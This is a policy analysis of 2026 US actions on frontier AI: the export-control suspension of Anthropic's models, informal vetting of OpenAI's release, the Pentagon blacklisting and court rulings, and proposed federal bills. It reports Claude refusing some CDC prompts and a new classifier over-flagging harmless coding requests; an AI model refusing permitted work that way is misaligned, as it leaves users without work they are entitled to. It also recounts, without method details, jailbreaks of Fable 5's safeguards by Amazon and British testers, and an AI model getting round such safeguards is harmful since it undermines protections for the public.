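The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Lutnick used a tool from these regulations called an *"is informed" letter*, in which the bureau privately tells one company that a certain kind of transaction now needs a licence. The requirement applies immediately, without the public comment period that a new rule normally involves. The department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letter to Anthropic was far broader, because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

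Lutnick cited two powers. The first covers exports that could serve military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The second lets the government place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the second power before.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the first power, the military-intelligence rule, concerns users from the listed countries, while the order also covered Canadians, Germans and Japanese. Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

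A more fundamental doubt was whether using an AI model is an export at all. When a customer sends a request, Anthropic's computers process it and return an answer. The model's *weights*, the numbers set during training that make it work, never leave the company's servers. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and in 2016 the bureau explained that potential access alone, which reveals nothing about the underlying technology, is not a release. It has also classified cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

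The department could answer that a foreign laboratory might copy much of a model through distillation, by training its own model on the original's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself had often warned that Chinese companies did this. Harvard Law Review has a good reply, based on how the regulations treat ordinary software. They exclude *object code*, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from it to the *source code* that programmers write. It is hard to see why the risk of distillation should make a model's answers a controlled release when object code is not one.

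Rozenshtein, a law professor, found the government's authority plausible on its face but thought it depended on what the department was controlling. A control on the weights would be the easiest to defend, but it would affect only the employees who handle them. A control on dangerous answers might also be lawful, because the regulations cover information needed to develop or use restricted items, which include some attack software. To ban all foreign use on that basis, however, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop such answers, which was the point in dispute. A control on access itself had the least support. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to the remote use of American technology, which suggested that existing law did not cover it.

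Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". He also raised the First Amendment, since courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. On 18 June, four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technology, and whether it had judged all models by the same standard. On 23 June, a legal technology company sued over the order. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later.

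The government's legal case was weak, but that did not help Anthropic immediately, because a court might have taken weeks or months to rule. In the meantime the company, which had recently filed to go public, would have faced possible prosecution. An agency can therefore take a model off the market on doubtful authority if the penalties are severe and the company cannot risk waiting for a ruling. It might not be able to keep an unwilling company's model off the market for a year, because a judge would probably have ruled by then.

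### The dispute over the grounds

The government's public case came mostly from Sacks and unnamed officials. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. In a post that Reece (2026) quotes, he wrote that the administration had acted "reluctantly" and that Anthropic's refusal to fix the flaw conflicted with its reputation for safety. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have prevented the order by moving to fix the problem or pausing access, instead of dismissing the report as an isolated finding.

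Anthropic replied that it could not properly answer the charge because nobody had specified it. Lutnick's letter contained no specific details of the security concern. As of 12 June, Anthropic had received only verbal evidence, and the demonstration it reviewed had shown a few minor flaws that were already known.

Anthropic later tested how much the bypass added to what attackers could already do. It reported on 30 June that several weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model it tested, even the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single demonstration of an attack. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work, which Fable 5's classifiers blocked as a precaution.

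Anthropic ran these comparisons in its own defence, but people outside the company also supported it. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report, which she had received from Anthropic, and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that ordinary defenders ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

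However, the comparisons only show that Amazon's researchers did not obtain anything new. A more determined attacker might still have used another bypass to reach the abilities that set Mythos apart. Britain's government testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), had reason to think so. On launch day, AISI team leader Xander Davies wrote that he and a colleague had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards for single questions within hours, and for some longer tasks after two more days. According to The Stack's *Anthropic forced to switch off new models by abrupt export control*, he called this substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak. Nobody has shown that the British work influenced the order, but it supports the officials' general worry better than the evidence they relied on.

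An administration official gave Axios another reason for the order, largely unrelated to Amazon's findings. The official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. If so, Anthropic could not have ended the shutdown quickly by repairing Fable 5. The controls did last a few weeks, but Anthropic also changed its safeguards in that time, so the timing fits both explanations.

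The best argument for the government is that officials who feared a leak of hacking ability should stop access first and settle the technical merits later. An export attorney in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds this persuasive. A suspension is easier to reverse than a leak, which would justify suspending access for some days while experts examined the report. It is a weaker reason for keeping Fable 5 offline until July, since Anthropic's technical staff had met officials at the Commerce Department by 15 June.

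### The withdrawal and its price

Senior technical staff from Anthropic reached Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the first talks with officials were at an impasse, Herrera and Nolan reported. The officials were reportedly demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model.

On Friday 26 June, Lutnick partly reversed the order. He allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could use it too. He kept the ban on Fable 5, so Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, returned before the model Anthropic had built for the public. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's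 Mythos* (2026).

He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. The models had been offline for 18 days, though the first institutions to regain Mythos 5 had been without it for about two weeks. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quoted the commitments Lutnick listed in his letter. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, report malicious activity to officials, and cooperate with them on "protocols and standards and releases" for these and later models.

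Lutnick also wrote that the department could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, notes that he set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The detailed terms of the commitments remained secret. Anthropic therefore has to guess how officials would interpret them.

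Anthropic also changed Fable 5, training a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company said the classifier stopped the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and expected the answers in the rest to be too vague to help an attacker. The percentage applies to one technique that Anthropic had already studied, so it is little evidence of how the model would resist a new one.

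This improvement has a drawback for programmers, because the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Alex Stamos, a security expert quoted in *Fable 6 The Return of the King*, argued that American laboratories would now have to refuse cyber requests much more readily. Anthropic had wanted to avoid some of these refusals, but it now blocks behaviour that it considers routine defensive work. This is good evidence that officials can influence a model's answers as well as its release date.

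Anthropic wrote that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the company's summary of their opinion is accurate, Lutnick restricted a model whose original safeguards his own department's specialists rated highly.

### GPT-5.6, customer by customer

A day after the June order, an administration official told Axios that it covered only Anthropic because other companies' models did not exceed Mythos's level. The official said any model at that level or above would have to go through the administration. No statute required this, and Trump's executive order of 2 June provided only for voluntary review.

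OpenAI was the first company subject to this informal rule. A source told Gold that OpenAI and the administration both considered GPT-5.6 "on par" with Mythos (*White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). After the White House asked for a limited launch, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff in a memo that officials were clearing access "customer by customer". A company ordinarily decides for itself which customers to trust with a restricted model, but here each customer also needed approval from an official who had no legal power to forbid the sale.

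OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of approved partners on 26 June, the same day that Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back. Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that OpenAI said publicly that such a process should not become the "long-term default". Altman wrote on X that he did not object to extensive safety testing, only to "the government picking the customers". OpenAI launched the model to the public on 9 July.

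The June order probably made the White House's request harder for OpenAI to refuse. Anthropic had declined to withdraw Fable 5 when officials asked, and had lost the model that evening. Both of Anthropic's new models were still offline when the White House approached OpenAI. No official is known to have threatened OpenAI with the same treatment, and none needed to, because the company could see what had happened to Anthropic. OpenAI also had its own reasons to cooperate. It believed that a limited launch would lead to a public one, and it was trying to persuade officials to adopt a more workable process.

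OpenAI never refused, so nobody knows whether officials would have tolerated an earlier public launch. More generally, the government's power over releases is hard to measure if companies comply with every request, because it is unclear whether they had a real choice.

### British testers and Mythos 5.1

Politico reported on 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director had made the September request for OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until an American review. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, Stan wrote. The American official who defended the request said its aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models.

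Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee earlier in September, according to Mint. Officials may have made the request privately before Politico learned of it, or Anthropic may have been keeping Mythos 5.1 to American organisations while it negotiated wider access with officials. In either case, officials had a say in whether an allied government could examine the model.

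De Zoete also wrote that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. This seems to conflict with the American official's claim that the policy applied to every new frontier model, unless US testers had finished with Astra first. The request may therefore have delayed British testing of some models without preventing it.

Such delays can make models less safe. AISI's testers made more reported progress against Fable 5 in three days than Amazon's researchers did, and a company that learns of a weakness before launch can fix it in time. Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, complained in June that while the export controls lasted, AISI could not help Anthropic fix the weaknesses that worried the US government. The US government's own testers at CAISI may well be at least as good as AISI's, but a second team often finds what the first one missed.

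### Whether brief and improvised acts amount to control

Sceptics think this falls well short of control. The export controls lasted less than three weeks and the limits on GPT-5.6 less than two weeks, after which both companies sold their models to the public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, observed that when Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had largely restored the market that existed before the order.

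The government also had no settled procedure. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic while White House offices dealt with OpenAI, and companies were unsure which was in charge. Brad Carson, who leads a political group that campaigns on AI safety, told Gold that the approach was "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) gave the ad hoc use of the law as one reason to doubt that the order would survive a court challenge. In August the administration finished a voluntary framework for testing models, but it had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

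The administration's feud with Anthropic probably made the measures against the company harsher rather than causing them. Some people read the order as a move against Anthropic alone, which would mean it reveals little about the government's power over other companies. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order in public. Rozenshtein also noted reports that the government had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities. But officials restricted OpenAI's model too, through their request to the company, even though Altman was on good enough terms with Trump to sit beside him at the G7 summit in June.

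People who think the government now decides reply that a short intervention can have lasting effects on how companies plan. A source described the effect of the order to Axios: "Companies will not screw with the White House." Anthropic has offered officials early access so they can test a model's safeguards as well as its abilities before a broad release. It has also promised to provide computing power for government testing and to show officials its reports on misuse before publishing them. These promises apply to models that did not exist in June.

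The lack of a procedure may strengthen this effect. A company that knew the official standard could test its model and, if it passed, launch it without asking anyone. In 2026 no such standard was public, so the safest course was to consult officials early and offer more than they might demand. Investors give companies another reason to be careful. Bove wrote that the risk of the government switching off Anthropic's models again might hinder its plan to go public.

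This influence has so far been narrow. In all three episodes, officials were concerned with who could use or test models with exceptional hacking skills. They did not tell either company what to train, and there is no sign that they helped set the thresholds for biological weapons or influenced OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. A company could lose control over when and to whom it releases its best hacking model and still keep nearly all of its other freedoms.

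Customers have begun to prepare for further shutdowns too. Spencer Fane advises companies that buy AI services to write contracts that cover the sudden loss of a model through government action, and to ask the seller to confirm that no export-control order is pending or threatened. It also recommends requiring sellers to show that they could substitute another model. Anthropic's customers had no such protection in June, because the standard remedies in their contracts covered brief or permanent technical failures but not an 18-day suspension.

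## The view that the government has mostly pushed against restrictions

People who hold a third view of who restricts AI models argue that federal officials have pressed for fewer limits more often than for new ones since January 2025, and that June 2026 was an exception. Trump had been removing rules on AI developers for almost seventeen months when the Commerce Department issued the June order, and they give more weight to that longer record. Their evidence includes the repeal of a federal duty to report on frontier models, an order against state AI laws, and the Pentagon's decision to blacklist Anthropic after it refused to drop two limits.

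### What Biden required and Trump repealed

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold the FRONTIER Act also uses, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences. Companies training or planning to train such a model had to describe the work and how they guarded against theft, report who held the model's weights, and share the results of *red-team* tests, in which people attack a model to find out what harm it could do.

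Congress had passed no AI statute that Biden could use, so he relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct industry for national defence and collect information from companies. His order did not limit any model, and a developer could report alarming test results and still release the model without violating the order. Officials learned early from the reports what companies were building, which they would need to know before deciding whether to restrict anything.

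Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. Three days later, he told officials to find and undo any agency actions under it that conflicted with his aim of American dominance in AI. He called the earlier policies "barriers to American AI innovation". The repeal ended companies' duty to report but not the government's testing of models, because OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily agreed to the testing in August 2024. Federal testers kept some access, on terms the companies could refuse to renew.

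In July 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan. According to Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, it proposed asking the public which federal regulations hold AI back, and changing procurement rules that stop agencies from using AI. Anthropic welcomed these proposals, along with more use of AI in defence. The plan also encouraged federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend discretionary money. But it also called for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and supported tighter export controls on advanced chips.

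Trump targeted state AI laws in an order of 11 December 2025, after the Senate had voted 99 to 1 that July to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. He could not repeal state laws himself, so he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court. He told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous and to deny some broadband funding to states that had them. He also directed the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state rules, which led to the proposed statement of July 2026, and asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress. The White House published its proposals in March 2026, but Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) called them a "loose AI playbook" that exposed divisions among Republicans.

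These measures removed or challenged duties that governments had placed on companies. They did not require Anthropic or OpenAI to weaken any safeguard, and both companies kept their safety frameworks. Some of the state laws that Trump opposed had little to do with dangerous capabilities. The policies of 2025 are good evidence that he opposed regulation. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, unlike those policies, shows officials pushing against limits that a company had chosen for itself.

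### The two uses Anthropic would not permit

Anthropic was an established military supplier before the dispute. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account and sets out the uncontested facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The military used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. The Claude Gov terms allowed some work that Anthropic's commercial terms did not, including offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack people without a human decision.

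In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on the department's platform GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so other suppliers faced the same demand.

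Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's position in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon official responsible for research and engineering. He argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also thought Claude was too unreliable for decisions in autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be so grave. That objection would weaken as models improved, but the objection to surveillance was partly about rights, and a more accurate model might make the problem worse.

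Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the local radio station WFMD. The two sides disagreed about whether a supplier could rule out a use that the law permitted, though if both meant what they said, they agreed about what the military should do with Claude in the near future.

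Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had other suppliers and they would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Biden had used the same law to learn about companies' safety tests. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

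### How a contract term differs from a safeguard

The two prohibitions were promises in a contract, and Anthropic had to rely on the Pentagon to keep them. A user who wants a forbidden answer from Fable 5 has to get past its classifiers, but no similar software would have stood in the way of a military customer that broke its promise. Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had it. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but the monitor could not block anything and Anthropic could not see the scores.

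A public safeguard has to stop criminals and other strangers whom the company cannot identify in advance, whereas the contract terms applied to a known customer with legal authority to collect intelligence and fight wars. This made Anthropic's position harder to justify, because it was asking an elected government to accept a private company's judgement about acts that might be lawful.

Both still count as limits a company sets, because Anthropic chose them itself and could reverse them. If Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses", the Pentagon could have done more with the same model, just as the public could do more with Fable 5 if Anthropic turned off its classifiers.

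Companies often use both methods against the same harm, and a model trained to refuse requests keeps that training after delivery. In 2025, for instance, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the CDC and outside partners to fix the problem. Nobody in the record accused the company of malice, but the government later cited the refusals as evidence that Claude might fail soldiers.

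### The designation and its effect

Trump responded at 3:47pm on 27 February, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and directed every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic.

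On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Governments usually use such powers to keep spyware and sabotaged equipment out of sensitive systems. The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

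Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the company had wanted an "approval role" in operational decisions. He later said this referred to a December meeting where Anthropic suggested that the Pentagon could call it in real time to ask for an exception to a prohibition. If his account is right, this is one of the Pentagon's better arguments, because a commander should not have to call a software company during an attack. But Anthropic's two prohibitions did not require such calls for most military work, and the company had offered the exception as a concession.

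Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, possibly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. The Congressional Research Service (2026) cites reports that the military used Claude in Maduro's capture and that Anthropic then asked about it. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to what the military had done.

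The Treasury and the State Department moved to drop Claude within days, and more than 100 of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company with concerns. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cost it 50 to 100% of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The company made that estimate while seeking a court's protection, and its business kept growing. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* compares the $200 million Pentagon agreement with Anthropic's annual revenue rate, which rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May. Claude also became the most popular free iPhone app in the United States the day after Trump's post.

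The damage would have been worse if the courts had not stopped the broadest measures in March. Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon's terms and sue, but a smaller company that depended on defence contracts might have had to accept them.

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one against each designation. In California, it also challenged Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's ban on doing business with the company. Lin suspended these measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled mostly for Anthropic.

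The statute in Lin's case concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin found that Anthropic did not fit that description. The government had given up its main claim, that Anthropic could access a deployed model through a backdoor, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. She also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, a day after the designation, saying they were "very close" to a contract. This suggests that he did not believe Anthropic might sabotage the military.

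Lin concluded that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by trying to make a public example of it for criticising them, and that they had denied it a fair process. She rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to buy from another supplier instead of Anthropic.

The other lawsuit went to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. On 25 September, its *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. This statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that training a model to refuse tasks could count as manipulation even if the company meant no harm. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department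 Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that he could therefore rule for the Pentagon without disputing Lin's reading of the other law.

Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. On that basis, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system built on Claude might not respond when needed. The risk is real because a model's refusals are hard to predict, but the evidence for it was weak. The CDC had been using a commercial model, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version of Claude Gov before the military uses it.

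Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the law to address threats such as foreign sabotage, and that the majority's reading would let officials threaten any contractor that refused their demands. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials from Republican and Democratic administrations later argued that no company could keep a promise of safe development if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation.

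The two courts disagreed about free speech. Lin thought officials had punished Anthropic for its public statements, while Katsas thought they had excluded it for refusing a contract term. Katsas's account is better evidence that the government pushes against companies' limits because, if he is right, Anthropic lost its military business over its limits. Under Lin's account, Anthropic might have avoided such severe treatment by staying quiet, even while keeping its limits.

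### Where the dispute stood before December

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant it, because in three major cases since 2018 the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive branch. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction, and a rehearing would not guarantee that Anthropic wins.

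In the meantime, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems and from the work contractors do for it. Lin's permanent injunction still protects Anthropic from the wider ban on commercial dealings, so a defence contractor can use Claude for unrelated business. The civilian procurement agency put Claude back on its platform after Lin's first ruling in March.

The Pentagon has been replacing Claude. By 1 May, it had agreements for classified work with xAI, Google and six other companies. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified work to other suppliers. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading at a value of almost $2 trillion, Michael repeated that the company was "definitely" a risk. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply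 Chain Risk* (2026), he said that Anthropic's terms forbade developing weapons and managing battlefields. That is broader than the two prohibitions in the court record, and he may have been describing Anthropic's ordinary terms or restrictions it had already offered to drop.

### The administration's reasons

Trump's main argument against slowing AI is that China would benefit. In mid-September 2026, he said the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", Axios reported. Later that month he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on 29 September he promised never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News and the Associated Press. He signed the Accord the same day, so he apparently did not regard voluntary controls as a brake.

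Competition with China is a serious reason to avoid rules that delay American research. It is a weaker reason for repealing Biden's order, which mostly involved collecting information that a few large companies already had. It is also a reason not to blacklist Anthropic. The former officials argued that the designation could deprive the government of advanced AI, including Mythos's hacking abilities, while the United States competes with China.

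Officials also argue that overregulation is costly. In his December 2025 order, Trump warned that fifty different sets of state rules would make compliance harder, especially for start-ups. That is a reasonable argument for one national standard, but the administration had not secured one to replace the state laws it opposed. Rules that cover only the largest training runs would also cost most start-ups nothing.

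The Pentagon's case rests on a different principle, that elected officials and their appointees should decide how the military acts within the law. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, defended the designation after Lin's ruling. He argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that the military faces operational uncertainty if a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology.

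Critics of self-governance object that nobody elected the companies' leaders, and that a supplier with different politics might forbid uses that most Americans support. Many people who distrust this administration could still accept that argument. It is a strong reason for the Pentagon to buy AI from someone else, but it does not explain why the Pentagon had to bar its contractors from choosing Claude, or why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from the contractors' unrelated business. Amodei had already accepted that the military makes military decisions and had offered to help it change suppliers.

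OpenAI's contracts make the principle harder to apply. OpenAI said in July that its contracts prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These terms resemble the limits Anthropic would not drop. The exact wording may leave the Pentagon more freedom, and Amodei dismissed OpenAI's protections as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. But if OpenAI has described its contracts accurately, the Pentagon can work with a supplier that sets some limits, and its quarrel with Anthropic was partly about trust and politics.

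### Whether one aim also explains the June order

One objection to this view is that the same administration issued the June order. Officials who only wanted fewer limits would not have threatened to prosecute Anthropic for giving foreigners access to a model, or asked OpenAI to delay a public launch.

One possible explanation is that officials want to control access to the models. In February, they objected to Anthropic deciding what the military could do with Claude, and in June to it deciding who else could use Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act fits this explanation well, because he would have forced Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon on the government's terms. The government's interest in Mythos also fits. News reports in April, which Lin cited, indicated that the National Security Agency had begun using the model about a month after the Pentagon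 declared Anthropic a risk. In May, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment".

A desire to control access does not explain the policies of 2025 nearly as well. Biden's order had required companies to tell the government about powerful models before release. An administration that wanted to control access would probably have kept that requirement or replaced it with something similar. Trump repealed it and did not set up a process for early government access until June 2026, and that process was voluntary.

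Trump and his officials may instead have changed their minds only about models that could break into American systems, while still opposing most limits. This fits the timing, since the federal measures to restrict particular frontier models came after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. It also explains why officials did not try to influence other safeguards, such as those against biological weapons. But it does not explain the Pentagon dispute, which began months earlier and concerned different uses.

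A third possibility is that the administration dislikes fixed rules more than it dislikes restrictions. Biden's order, the state laws and Anthropic's contract terms all set requirements or prohibitions in advance. Lutnick's letters and the White House's request to OpenAI let officials decide each case as it arose. Trump's remark about a strong and smart president reflects the same preference for personal judgement. This explanation accounts for more of the record than the others, but it is the hardest to disprove because most governments like discretion. Trump has also asked Congress for a federal AI law, though mainly one that would displace state rules.

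Alarm over Mythos is the simplest explanation of the June order, but the wish for control better explains the Pentagon's conduct. If a future model were very capable in general but no better at hacking than its rivals, officials who wanted control over access would still ask to approve its first customers, while officials worried only about cyberattacks would let the company release it as it liked.

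## The view that limits should rest on a statute

Supporters of a statute argue that a company can rewrite its own policy when a limit becomes inconvenient, and that an official can treat two companies differently without explaining why. They want Congress to decide which models need testing, who may stop a release, and on what grounds.

### The companies and politicians who want one

Some of these supporters run the companies that came under pressure in June 2026. Anthropic answered the June order by asking for a process that was transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. Altman objected more narrowly to "the government picking the customers". On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. The company had also openly supported licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

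The companies would also benefit from a statute in ways that have little to do with safety. One federal law could replace several state laws, and clear rules would reduce the risk of another sudden shutdown. The companies may therefore prefer a milder law than their critics do.

Brad Carson called the government's approach to Fable 5 "possibly lawless". His group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, campaigns for stricter AI rules, so he was objecting to how officials used their power rather than to their having it.

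Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants compulsory government reviews of AI models. He said on 17 November that it was very important to be "actually looking at these models before they're deployed", MeriTalk reported. He thinks private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The clearances matter most for weapons, because a tester may need secret knowledge to recognise a dangerous answer. An aide to Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee made a similar distinction in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The aide suggested that national security experts run the tests on biological and nuclear weapons, and that outside groups test whether AI agents deceive their operators.

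Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, says in MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* that there is "too much of a collective action problem" for companies to police themselves. A company that delays a model to make it safer may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, so all of them may release sooner than they would like. A law would bind all the American rivals but not Chinese companies, and Schiff describes the problem as global.

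### Five federal bills

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several ways to turn these arguments into law. The table compares five of them. Two rely on *independent verification organisations*, private bodies that assess developers' safety work.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | American AI Security Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for bigger companies | Systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the past year | Foundation models covered by Commerce Department rules | Frontier developers (exact threshold not reported) | Developers of advanced models (exact threshold not reported) |
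| **Who tests** | Independent verification organisations | Nobody; companies must be able to shut systems down | The NSA | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| **Can officials block a release?** | Yes, by emergency order, if there is an imminent catastrophic risk | Not in advance; Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | Yes, until the developer carries out the NSA's recommendations, unless the government misses its deadline | Yes, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | Yes, every covered model needs approval |
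| **Penalties** | Up to $1 million per violation for each day | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order | Not reported | Liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Not reported |
| **Effect on state law** | The July text displaces state rules on the same subjects; a revision keeps stronger ones | Not reported | Not reported | Keeps stronger state laws | Keeps stronger state laws |
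| **Status** | July text in a House committee; revision under way | In a House committee | Introduced 10 November; in two House committees | Discussion draft | Introduced 3 December |

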